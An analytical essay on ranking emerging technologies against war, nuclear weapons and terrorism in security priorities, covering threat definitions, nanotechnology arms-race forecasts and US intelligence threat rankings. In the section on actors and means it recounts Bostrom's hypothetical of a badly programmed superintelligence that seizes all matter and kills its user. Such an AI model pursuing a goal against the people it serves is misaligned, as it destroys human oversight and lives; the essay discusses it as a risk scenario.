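# Whether emerging technologies should outrank conventional geopolitical threats in security priorities

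## What does it mean for one threat to outrank another?

A government sets its security priorities by choosing which dangers get money, staff and its leaders' attention. For decades the main candidates have been war between states, nuclear arsenals, the spread of nuclear weapons and terrorism. Since the 1990s some analysts have argued that nanotechnology, superintelligent AI and information technologies will come to matter more for security than terrorism or nuclear proliferation. Others reply that wars, arsenals and armed groups already exist, while the technological dangers are often forecasts.

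The disagreement becomes practical when there is a budget to divide. Suppose a security service can afford one more team of analysts, and the team can work on only one of two threats. The service knows that a group is plotting attacks this year. It also has some reason to think that a technology that does little harm today could, in ten years, kill far more people than the group ever will.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has had to make such choices. It cut back somewhat on counter-terrorism to prepare for hostile states, and its director general, Ken McCallum, spoke in a recorded interview of "finite" resources and "uncomfortable choices", according to The Guardian's *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024). Those were both familiar threats, but in a speech in October 2026 McCallum added AI to the threats competing for resources. *MI5 opens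 an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, its third such center after those for terrorism and state threats. The experts come from the government's cybersecurity center, its AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency, so the new center presumably takes them away from other work. Yet in the same speech McCallum called a terrorist attack "highly likely" and said that the terrorism and state-threat missions were now of roughly equal scale, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026).

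### Threat and risk

Intelligence analysts usually define a threat as the capability to do harm combined with the intent to do it. In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer expressed this as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. Vandepeer's thesis on intelligence analysis, *Rethinking Threat* (2011), shows that British and American agencies were working this way well before Singer's paper. As the scholar Richard Betts pointed out, multiplying the terms means that if either is zero, so is the threat. Britain, for example, does not plan against French nuclear missiles, although they could destroy London.

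Intent can also disappear while the weapons stay. Greenhough observes in *The origin of threat assessment* that the fall of the Soviet Union ended the Cold War threat by removing the intent, but left the capability. A threat that ends that way can return quickly because nobody has to rebuild the arsenal.

The opposite case is an enemy with plenty of intent but less capability than it used to have. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, a yearly public report on the main threats to the country, that al-Qaeda and ISIS still intend to attack the United States but are much weaker than at their peaks. The agencies thought the most likely attacker was a lone sympathizer already living in the country. The US Department of Homeland Security's word for this kind of actor is "adversary." Its *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) notes that an adversary may have intent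 without capability, while a threat has both.

Vandepeer argues that the model suited states, whose forces an analyst could roughly count, but is too simple for small, shapeless groups such as those behind the attacks of 2001 in the United States, 2002 in Bali and 2005 in London. The model fits technologies even worse, because a laboratory technique has no intent. Taken literally, Singer's product of capability and intent makes the technique no threat until someone intends to use it for harm.

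Official usage avoids this problem with a looser definition. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, reproduces one from the same DHS lexicon, under which a threat is any natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to do harm. An earthquake is a threat under that definition, and a technology can be one too. Because the lexicon contains both ideas, two officials could disagree about whether AI is "a threat" while agreeing on every fact about it.

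Risk, by contrast, is the potential for an unwanted outcome, and it depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad the consequences would be, according to the DHS definition that FEMA reproduces. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) divides the consequences into scope (how many people are affected) and intensity (how badly each is affected), and treats probability separately. The extreme case is an existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify, though it might destroy the cities it hit. Anyone who ranks threats by existential risk alone will therefore place some horrifying wars rather low.

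Probability here means the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk that was present in 1945, because people must act on what they know. This matters for technologies that nobody has built, because a forecast danger can be a real risk in this sense and later turn out to have been impossible, so reasonable worry does not show that the danger exists.

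### The items being ranked

In this dispute, a "conventional" threat is an established one. The category includes war between states, existing nuclear arsenals, nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Nuclear weapons are central to it, even though "conventional" means non-nuclear in military usage. Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to more states or groups. It is separate from the danger of the arsenals that Russia, the United States and others already hold, which could double in size without any new country getting the bomb. Terrorism is violence, mostly against civilians, by groups or individuals with political or religious aims.

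An emerging technology is one whose main security effects still lie ahead or are only beginning. Two examples recur in the argument: superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Molecular nanotechnology, sometimes called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed method of building products atom by atom with programmable machines. It is largely unrelated to the nanomaterials already used in coatings and sunscreens.

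"AI" is a broad term by comparison. McCallum said in the October speech that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and their methods of attack. This is evidence about AI tools now in circulation, but only indirect evidence about superintelligence. A ranking that lists "AI" as a single entry will tend to treat the threat as being as certain as the existing tools and as large as the hypothetical system.

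### Larger now, larger later, or next in line

The statement that AI outranks terrorism can mean that AI is the larger danger today, that it will become the larger danger by some later date, or that it deserves the next dollar or the next hour of an analyst's time. Writers often conflate these claims, but one can easily be true when another is false.

By any measure of possible harm, the Russian nuclear arsenal is a larger danger today than a lone attacker with a truck. Yet a new analyst could be more useful working on the truck threat. If a large staff already watches the missile silos, a newcomer there would learn nothing the others had missed, whereas a counter-terrorism desk with three people and more leads than they can read would need the help. Where to put extra effort depends on how much that effort would change. Bostrom includes this in his notion of a serious risk. Other things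 equal, he considers a risk more serious if human action can shift its probability by a significant amount. The DHS entry on cost-effectiveness similarly compares options by what each delivers per unit of cost.

Defending against a danger can also be a poor use of money today even if the danger is certain to grow. Even if it had been certain in 2002 that molecular nanotechnology would become deadlier than nuclear weapons by the middle of the century, a defense ministry would have had no machine to detect and no design to defend against. A little research might have been worth paying for, but a large defensive program would probably have aimed at the wrong thing. The ministry could have kept that money until it knew more.

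A threat's current size also doesn't determine its future size. In 2015 ISIS held large parts of Iraq and Syria, and its attacks around Paris that November killed 130 people. By 2019 it had lost its territory. An analyst who ranked ISIS near the top in 2015 was right at the time, but would have been wrong to give it the same rank in a plan for 2020.

The reverse is possible as well: a danger can deserve money before anyone knows how large it is. McCallum had already said in the previous year's speech that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, as BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reported. The job of the center that followed is to "separate the bluster from the realities", in McCallum's phrase. MI5 is paying for an estimate. The decision to open the center fits with AI being a greater danger than terrorism, and it fits equally well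 with AI being a much smaller one about which ministers keep getting contradictory advice. (McCallum did say, according to Constantin, that the center would give government "a single version of the truth".)

Published rankings should be read with the same care. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists sudden ways for humanity to end, including nanotechnology, nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, ordered by his rough estimate of how probable each was to cause extinction. He offered the order as a basis for discussion. A reader who accepted all of it would still have to ask what money could do about each threat before using it to set a budget.

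### Actors and means

Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) summarizes McCallum's October speech as a list, the usual format. But the entries are of different kinds. Russia, Iran and terrorist groups are actors that have aims, pick targets and adapt when blocked. For example, McCallum said that Moscow turned to volunteers and paid criminals after Western governments expelled some 1,000 Russian officials. For most of the speech, he described AI as a tool that attackers use to probe computer networks or to produce propaganda for one particular reader.

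DHS distinguishes an adversary from an "attack method", which it defines as the manner and means, including the weapon, that an adversary may use. Its example is terrorists using an aircraft as a weapon. Nobody after September 2001 had to decide whether airliners or al-Qaeda posed the greater threat, but asking whether AI or terrorism is the greater threat can similarly compare a means of attack with the people who might use it.

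The *Annual Threat Assessment* also mixes kinds of threat. Terrorists and drug traffickers appear in a chapter on the homeland, AI and quantum computing in a chapter on technology, and cyber operations in a chapter on "threat vectors" that also covers the world region by region. A Russian cyberattack that relied on AI could go in several places. This overlap is harmless in a survey but leads to double counting in a ranking. If AI helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, the deaths belong under both headings, and whichever heading the analyst chooses moves up the list. Conventional threats have the same problem, since nuclear weapons are means, the states that own them are actors, and proliferation is the process by which new actors acquire them.

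How dangerous a technology is depends on who has it, and experts who agree about the technology can disagree about which actors pose the greater concern. According to CNN, McCallum worried that comparatively unsophisticated actors might gain capability from AI if governments failed to put effective guardrails around it. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes on biological weapons, thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern. Lentzos argues that AI amplifies existing expertise, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers. McCallum agrees that nobody has yet carried out this kind of misuse. A comparison can accommodate both views if it ranks scenarios that each specify a kind of actor, a means and a date, rather than broad categories such as "AI" and "terrorism".

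Superintelligence is hard to fit into this division. McCallum said that there is no historical experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are", and Reuters reports the view that AI is a risk in itself, apart from its use by others. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine told by its makers to solve a mathematical problem converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The machine has overwhelming capability and a goal but no ill will, and it is unclear whether a badly specified goal counts as intent in Singer's sense. Self-replicating nanomachines that escaped by accident would be even harder to classify, because there would be no adversary. One of the main points in dispute is how much of the threat from new technologies will come through existing adversaries.

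### The time horizon

Every ranking of threats covers some period, and changing the period can reverse the order. The American agencies say their 2026 assessment covers the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". A technology whose worst effects are ten years away counts for almost nothing in a one-year ranking, however bad those effects would be. The same technology may dominate a thirty-year ranking, and the two rankings would not contradict each other.

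The agencies sometimes look beyond their one-year horizon. They project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they include threats where attention now may head off something worse later. This suggests a second measure of urgency, which is how long a defense takes to build. For example, no country yet has a quantum computer able to break the encryption that protects banking, medical and government data. But a spy service can store intercepted messages today and read them once such a machine exists, and replacing the encryption takes years, so governments have to start before the machine is built. Waiting might be sensible if they could install the defense in a week.

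Looking further ahead raises the chance of conventional threats as well as technological ones. A war with a 1 percent chance of starting in any given year has roughly a one in four chance of starting at some point in thirty years, if the yearly odds stay the same. Comparing thirty years of AI development with one year of terrorist plots would therefore favor AI regardless of the evidence. Forecasters also usually disagree about when a technology will arrive. One who expects superintelligence in three years and another who expects it in thirty can agree on how dangerous it would be and still give a government opposite advice about next year's budget.

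## Why was nanotechnology once expected to matter more than nuclear weapons?

In November 1995 David Jeremiah, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a conference in Palo Alto that molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power. Stanford FSI's *Nano-tech* quotes the speech, including his warning that ill-informed policymakers might restrict the technology. He feared this would hold back useful commercial work and give an irrevocable lead to anyone who ignored the restrictions.

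The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular manufacturing, or production by molecular nanotechnology, in a 1981 paper and then, for general readers, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). It relied on the assembler, a programmable machine of molecular size that would build a product a few atoms at a time by holding reactive molecules and pressing them together at exactly the right spot. A single assembler would need thousands of years to make anything visible, but it could also make another assembler. The number of assemblers would double with each round of copying, and once there were enough, they could all switch to making goods or weapons.

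### From fast copying to a first strike

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), from the next conference in the same series, gave the fullest account of why nanotechnology might be worse than nuclear weapons. Gubrud gave little weight to exotic inventions such as a germ that kills only people with certain genes. "It is easy to kill," Gubrud wrote, but hard to do it with impunity when the enemy is numerous and well armed.

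The argument starts with speed. Gubrud supposed that a mature assembler might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. A country could then raise a huge stock of assemblers within hours, have them build larger machines, and have those build the weapons, finishing in perhaps a day. Only the supply of materials and energy would limit the total. (Early systems would be slower, Gubrud conceded, and might need vats of fluid and special ingredients.)

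Suppose two equal rivals both have self-replicating machines, but one starts building later. If the stock doubles every T minutes, a delay of d minutes leaves the late starter behind by a factor of 2^(d/T). As Gubrud put it, one lost generation means a two-to-one disadvantage. At fifteen minutes per generation, an hour's delay means sixteen to one. Gubrud thought even a few-to-one advantage might assure the success of a surprise attack, so neither government could safely let the other begin first.

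The early starter's lead would also last only some hours, because the late starter would have caught up by the time both countries had used up the available matter and energy. This would give the early starter a strong reason to use its advantage before losing it. Gubrud made this point about a weaker country that starts building in secret and sees that its enemies have noticed.

Strategists call an arms race unstable if pulling ahead brings a real advantage, and a crisis unstable if striking first does. By the later Cold War, nuclear weapons had made both advantages look small. Each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first, and a few thousand more warheads did not change that. Gubrud thought the worst danger had come earlier, in the thirteen years between the first Soviet bomb and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the weapons were new and changing quickly, and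 that those years were the best available guide to what assemblers would bring.

The incentive to strike first was clearest at sea. Nuclear deterrence relies partly on missile submarines that an enemy cannot find, and nothing as big as a submarine could hide in an ocean full of tiny sensors. Small fighting machines from both sides would mingle in the same water at very short range. An attacker could order all of its machines to fire at the same instant, while the victim's warning could travel no faster than light. As each side added machines, the distance between enemies and the time needed for a strike would shrink, so the advantage of striking first would grow. Gubrud expected the same problem to be worse among weapons in orbit.

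A country that struck first could still lose its cities to nuclear retaliation, but Gubrud described several ways in which an advanced country might escape this. It could dig deep shelters for its whole population within days, build small interceptors in almost any number, and sneak insect-sized saboteurs into the enemy's arsenal. Even if these measures worked imperfectly, they could do harm, because leaders who believed they could win a nuclear war would be less afraid to start one.

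This is the weakest part of the argument. The schemes assume a large one-sided lead, which Gubrud thought unlikely. A threatened nuclear power could also build more bombs. Gubrud estimated that the United States could make hundreds of thousands with existing methods, and assemblers could raise the number into the millions. Very small machines are also probably vulnerable to radiation. The paper concludes that deterrence "will become obsolete", but much of its analysis points to a world with far more nuclear weapons, where nanotechnology would be dangerous largely because it made the nuclear threat worse.

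Treder (2005), a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that secrecy would add to the danger. A nuclear program needs a big industrial effort that outsiders can track, but a country with molecular manufacturing could turn an approved design into vast numbers of weapons overnight, and its neighbors would have almost no way of knowing how much it could make. Counting its existing missiles would be of little use, because it could quickly build many more. Treder granted that this uncertainty might make leaders cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to strike early. Treder also expected trade to lose its restraining effect, since countries that made everything at home would need one another less.

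Gubrud was less pessimistic about inspection. Outsiders can check a promise not to build huge masses of arms, or the facilities for making them, if governments let monitors in. But governments tend to abandon such arrangements in a crisis, so inspectors would have to be in place well before anyone felt threatened.

### From rival states to individuals

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a widely known essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) shifted the worry from governments to individuals. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that a bomb goes off only once, but one self-replicating robot can become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not, so small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

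Joy's fear of a lone fanatic is hard to reconcile with Gubrud's fear of an arms race. Gubrud thought it foolish to expect a small team to develop assemblers in the near term, and imagined programs costing billions of dollars. Both fears could be right only if large programs built the first assemblers and the machines or their designs then leaked. That is possible, since an assembler can make another assembler, but governments would then face the arms race before the lone fanatic.

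Bostrom included both worries in his 2002 list of sudden ways for humanity to end. The first five entries were, in order, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the world being a computer simulation that gets shut down, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered pathogen. Bostrom thought that a destructive replicator would be much easier to design than a defense against it, and that making one would not require rare isotopes or a large, conspicuous plant. He also discussed the arms race between states, with the same two kinds of instability that Gubrud had described.

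Bostrom ranked accidental release only sixth. In this scenario, known as "gray goo", escaped replicators consume the biosphere. He considered it a smaller concern because engineers could make replicators depend on an ingredient not found in nature. He ranked nuclear war second partly because he doubted it would kill everyone.

By 2006 the argument had reached *Air & Space Power Journal*, a US military publication. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, Vandermolen (2006), a Navy officer, expected arms build-ups to take weeks or months rather than the hours Gubrud expected. Vandermolen also feared "nano hackers" who would make real viruses for the thrill that others get from computer viruses, and wanted international regulation. Foresight Institute's *National security implications of long-term nanotechnology* highlighted the paper's comparison of doing nothing to giving every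 country nuclear reactors and assuming that none will make bombs. In 2008, an Oxford poll of experts still included nanotechnology weapons among possible causes of human extinction.

These warnings were closer to one forecast repeated than to a growing consensus. They assumed the kind of machine Drexler described. Jeremiah and Gubrud both spoke at conferences of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, and Vandermolen drew on Joy. These writers added reasoning about the consequences if somebody built the machines. They said much less about whether anybody could, and Gubrud stated in 1997 that "no one is even close".

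### The dispute over feasibility

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate at Rice University. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world" (quoted in Altmann (2005), *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*). He argued that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". Real fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction site, and the atom they carried would tend to stick to them.

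Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that his proposals had never included such fingers. That December the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a longer exchange, introduced by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. According to the Foresight Institute, which is not a neutral source on the dispute, Smalley now accepted that an assembler could do precise chemistry with something like an enzyme or a ribosome, the structure that builds proteins inside a cell. His new objection was that such controlled chemistry needs water. Drexler wrote in a letter the following June, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse his claim about water.

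The military importance of nanotechnology depends largely on whether precise molecular assembly can work without water and soft biological parts. Cells prove that molecular machines can build things, and Vandermolen cited nature's ability to turn dirt, water and sunlight into timber, but living things do not make jet engines. If precise assembly works only under biological conditions, the result would be an advanced form of biotechnology. That could still be terrible, as Joy feared, but it would not obviously let a country produce missiles and interceptors within hours. Gubrud's arms race requires machines that can work quickly in hard materials, and the example of the cell does not show that such machines are possible.

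Altmann thought the exchange had clarified little. He knew of no refereed paper that criticized the basic concept, and he thought the idea did not obviously break any law of nature, so he recommended taking it seriously as a possibility in principle. A 2004 essay in The New Atlantis went further and said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. The lack of a successful refutation supports Drexler less than it seems to, because by Altmann's account mainstream scientists had practically ignored molecular nanotechnology, and people seldom publish refutations of ideas they ignore.

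Meanwhile, Drexler was changing the design. In a 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix, Treder's co-founder, argued that a molecular factory did not need free-roaming replicators. In the newer scheme, as Vandermolen describes it, tiny fabricators would build more fabricators, but only with outside help, including materials and instructions from the factory around them. They would then make very small parts, which other machinery would join into larger ones. If the parts double in size at each stage, thirty stages would take them from about a nanometer to about a meter.

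Gray goo became a remote worry under this scheme, since a fabricator that cannot leave its factory cannot spread through the environment and consume it. The danger of an arms race remained, because fabricators would still multiply exponentially, which is all that Gubrud's arithmetic requires. Phoenix and Drexler themselves considered weapons a greater problem than runaway replication. Although they had given up the most famous danger of nanotechnology, they still accepted the one that had led people to compare it with nuclear weapons.

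### What the money bought

Governments spent heavily on nanotechnology, but mostly not on the kind once expected to matter more than nuclear weapons. The term had come to cover almost any work on structures smaller than 100 nanometers. According to Altmann, funding for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative grew from $270 million in fiscal year 2000 to a requested $849 million for 2004, and a quarter to a third of the money went to the Defense Department.

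Some of the politicians may not have noticed the change. The New Atlantis essay said that lawmakers thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, when the industry was actually aiming for products such as stain-free trousers. The industry wanted to distance itself from him. Congress considered including a study of molecular manufacturing in its nanotechnology bill, but the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, meaning molecules that arrange themselves by ordinary chemistry. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, said that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions", according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

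Altmann reviewed the likely military uses of the kind of nanotechnology that was being funded, leaving molecular manufacturing aside, and estimated how soon each might arrive and how much it would change. He expected radical advances in electronics, computers and materials. For nuclear weapons he foresaw only modest improvements, such as better safety and fusing mechanisms and more computer modeling of warheads. He listed a very small pure-fusion bomb as speculative and gave no date for it. He was more alarmed by chemical and biological agents that would attack a particular organ or genetic pattern, and by tiny armed robots in the hands of terrorists. He proposed banning nearly all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimeters.

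Altmann expected most of the weapons on his list to arrive in five to twenty years, and most of those periods had passed by 2025. His record is mixed. Small computers and sensors are everywhere, and small armed drones have become ordinary weapons of war. But no army is known to have the antipersonnel guided missiles, a few millimeters in size, that he thought might arrive within ten years. The drones owe their success mainly to cheap motors, batteries, cameras and chips. The chips could be called nanotechnology because their smallest parts are well under 100 nanometers, but that definition is broad enough to include every telephone.

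Nine years after Altmann, Kosal (2014) reported in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted new class of weapons "remains to be realized". The applications already in use gave little sign that nanotechnology would transform warfare, at least for a very long time. One scientific conference that Kosal attended featured coated particles that stop heavy bleeding and shoe-sole materials that generate electricity from walking.

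Kosal's breakdown of the Pentagon's proposed 2013 nanotechnology budget suggests that the common claim that nanotechnology turned into materials science is only roughly right. Of the $289.4 million total, $138 million was for basic research on nanoscale phenomena and processes, $95.6 million for devices and systems, and $32.7 million for nanomaterials. Nanoscale manufacturing, the heading closest to Drexler's program, was to get $6.2 million, or about 2 percent. The government would presumably have spent more if it had believed Jeremiah.

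Russia came closer to acting on the forecast. In 2007 Vladimir Putin announced a $7 billion nanotechnology project, and a senior minister, Sergei Ivanov, said the field could "drastically change all perceptions about modern warfare". By 2013 state auditors were accusing the government's nanotechnology company, RusNano, of putting about $40 million into shell companies and $450 million into a silicon factory that did not work. Kosal, who could find no figures for the military share, doubted Russian research would get past the basic stage any time soon. Gubrud had predicted that a race would probably begin once assemblers seemed achievable with about five years' effort. Governments never came to believe assemblers were that close, so the prediction remains untested.

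### A late forecast or a wrong one?

As of late 2026, nobody is known to have built a molecular assembler or a fabricator. Researchers can move single atoms on a surface with scanning-probe microscopes, as they already could when Altmann wrote, but that is very far from building a machine that copies itself.

Some of these forecasts have held up worse than others. Treder was wrong when he wrote in 2005 of a threat "just over the horizon". Gubrud said that assemblers might arrive within the first few decades of the century, which is starting to look optimistic but could still prove right. Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first but gave no date. His forecast therefore can't be late, but it also gives little help to anyone who has to set a budget.

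*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) again lists nanotechnology as a danger, under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". Their concern comes from AI rather than a laboratory breakthrough. They argue that if AI systems take over most research, a century of technical progress could fit into a decade, and inventions that now seem remote could arrive while institutions still move at their usual pace. They imagine printers that could make almost any stable structure, including nonbiological viruses and "mirrored" bacteria that human immune systems could hardly fight. Their proof that some such manufacturing is possible is again the living cell, and the route they describe runs through synthetic biology, so the earlier doubt about hard materials applies to their version as well.

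There is also reason for caution about how soon AI could make molecular manufacturing possible. AI should speed up research most where scientists can rely on reasoning or simulation, and least where they need slow or expensive experiments. Molecular manufacturing requires both kinds of work. AI systems might design and simulate thousands of molecular machines, but people would still have to build the first one, using tools that may not exist yet. The simulations could also show that Smalley was right to argue that molecular assemblers can't work.

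Gubrud had allowed for AI from the beginning. He wrote that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers proved unworkable, because a fully automated industry can also build more of itself, though more slowly. The pressure to strike first depends on how quickly the machines multiply, whatever they are made of. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the number of working robots might at first double in a matter of months. If it doubles every six months, a country that starts one month late is about 11 percent behind and has had time to watch by satellite as the other side builds its factories. If it doubles every week, which they consider possible at the peak, the same delay leaves the country's robots outnumbered by about twenty to one.

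The early writers may have been wrong about the mechanism but right about the pattern. If so, advanced AI would come before assemblers, the order Gubrud liked least. Early assemblers would have given the world some time to get used to industry that copies itself. After advanced AI, the step from breakthrough to mass deployment would probably be too quick to control.

Even a revival of this kind would not mean that nanotechnology should have outranked nuclear weapons in the 1990s. A ranking depends on both what assemblers would do and how likely they were to exist, and the case for putting nanotechnology first was strong only on the former. Gubrud, for one, did not ask governments to turn away from nuclear weapons. The paper called nuclear disarmament "an urgent priority", and the most important other step it proposed was a treaty against weapons in orbit and ground-based attacks on satellites.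 The United States had recently tested a laser for such attacks.

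## How have governments ranked threats since 2001?

No American intelligence chief has put nanotechnology at the top of the public list of threats, though other topics have held that position and been replaced. The rankings are easy to trace because the chiefs have described the main threats to Congress in open session nearly every year since the 1990s. The head of the CIA gave this statement until 2005, and the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, has given it since. Congress has made the written report, now called the Annual Threat Assessment, a legal requirement.

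The agencies neither number the threats nor score them. Journalists and politicians therefore tend to read the order of topics as the ranking.

| Year | What came first | Where terrorism came |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Second |
| 2001 | Terrorism | First |
| 2002 | Terrorism | First |
| 2009 | The global economic crisis | Second |
| 2010 | Cyber | Third |
| 2013 | Cyber | Second, with organized crime |
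| 2014 | Cyber | Third, after counterintelligence |
| 2015 | Cyber | Third, after counterintelligence |
| 2017 | Cyber | Third, after emerging technologies |
| 2018 | Cyber | Third, after weapons of mass destruction |
| 2021 | China | Last of seven transnational issues |
| 2025 | Drug cartels | Second |
| 2026 | Drug cartels | After drugs, other crime and migration |

### Reading the order

George Tenet, then head of the CIA, put terrorism first among threats in February 2001, seven months before the attacks of September 11. A year earlier, he had discussed it second, after weapons of mass destruction, calling it "another threat with worldwide reach" (Tenet, 2000).

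Cyber threats, meaning spying and sabotage through computer networks, led the U.S. intelligence community's threat list in 2010, fell behind terrorism for two years, and then ranked first from 2013 to 2019. Garamone (2013) remarked in a Defense Department news release, *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*, that people would have laughed at this ranking ten years earlier. Terrorism and organized crime came next in 2013, followed by the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber Tops Intel Community’s 2013 Global Threat Assessment* (2013). But James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had put cyber first only among threats that cross borders. He covered individual countries later, in a regional section of the report, so the order did not show whether he thought hackers were more dangerous than the Russian army.

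The 2014 and 2015 lists are nearly identical. Both begin with cyber, counterintelligence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, space and organized crime, in that order, even though Russia seized Crimea and ISIS captured Mosul and declared a caliphate between the two reports. Counterintelligence (stopping spies and leaks) had moved above terrorism in the 2014 list, probably because Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked a huge store of the agencies' secrets since the previous report.

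Emerging technologies have already outranked terrorism in this limited sense. The 2017 report, the first under Dan Coats, had a section on "emerging and disruptive technologies", including AI, directly after cyber. In the 2018 report, also under Coats, the section fell to fifth, behind terrorism. Nothing obvious happened in between to make AI look less dangerous. Small moves like this may reflect editing more than anyone's judgment of the threat.

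The biggest change came in 2021, when Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, told the Senate in spoken testimony that China was an "unparalleled priority" for the agencies. The written report begins with a chapter on China, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. Terrorism comes after the pandemic, climate change, emerging technology, cyber, drugs and migration. The change was partly one of layout, since earlier reports had put the countries at the back, but moving them to the front was still a decision.

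The first report of Donald Trump's second term, in 2025, changed the layout again. It opened with drug cartels, Islamist extremists and other foreign criminals, and China moved back to the second chapter, although its army and navy had grown in the meantime.

### The March 2026 edition

The U.S. Intelligence Community took the same approach further in its 2026 assessment. The first chapter, on the homeland, covers drug cartels, other gangs, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic, in that order. The second covers AI and quantum computing. The third covers war, space, cyber and weapons of mass destruction, followed by the regions. The overview of China, which came first in 2021, is on page 21.

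The homeland chapter of the 2026 US intelligence report begins with the agencies' "top concerns", which are organized crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not among them, although the headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) could suggest that it topped the list. AI comes before nuclear weapons in the table of contents, but so does the Arctic. The article itself describes AI as a "major subtheme" that shapes the other threats. It also says, fairly, that AI is far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 reports.

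The AI section is a little over a page long, about the same as the one on migration. Most of it is about which country will lead, so a reader could conclude that the main danger of AI is the United States falling behind. The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", judge that China aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, and explain why advanced chips matter. They warn briefly that people must keep control of the machines and that engineers should reduce the risks of autonomous systems before anyone deploys them widely. They do not estimate how likely an AI disaster is or discuss superintelligence.

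The written section on cyber threats does not mention AI. In spoken testimony, however, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She cited attackers who had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services and religious institutions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Nanotechnology appears under weapons of mass destruction, in a list of techniques that could lead to new biological threats.

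The technology chapter also fits awkwardly into a report that mainly covers the year ahead. The agencies expect AI's effects to grow "during the coming years" and call the timeframe for quantum computing unclear. If they had kept strictly to the one-year horizon, the chapter would probably have come later or been shorter.

Gabbard told the senators that the assessment's order followed "the structure of priorities" in the president's National Security Strategy, which starts with the homeland. She also said that the contents were the agencies' views and not her own. Both statements can be true if the White House set the order and analysts wrote the judgments. In that case, the order is partly political, and citing it as the agencies' ranking of dangers gives it too much weight.

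Migration is the clearest example of the effect. The agencies reported that encounters with migrants at the southwest border in January 2026 were 83.8 percent lower than a year earlier, and they expected people abroad to remain deterred, but they still listed migration before terrorism and nuclear missiles. Drugs are different, because fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the latest twelve months. An analyst who ranked threats by current American deaths might have put drugs first under any president.

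Politics may also influence what the agencies leave out. In 2024, according to Defense One, senior intelligence officials told Congress that AI would help hostile actors interfere in elections and that Russia was already using it in influence operations. The 2026 report and hearing barely mentioned the subject. In the meantime, the Trump administration had been dismantling federal efforts against misinformation and had closed a State Department office that worked on it. European officials were still interested. In the week of the hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

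### Right on paper in 2001

Before September 11, the US government's published threat ranking correctly put al-Qaeda at the top. On February 7, 2001, Tenet (2001), in *Usama bin Ladin as America's "Most Serious" Threat*, called international terrorism the "highest priority" threat and Osama bin Laden's network the most immediate and serious part of it. In *Tenet Puts Bin Laden First Among a World of Threats*, the Los Angeles Times reported the warning, including that bin Laden had declared all US citizens to be targets, that the pool of possible recruits was growing, and that the network was planning operations over the internet.

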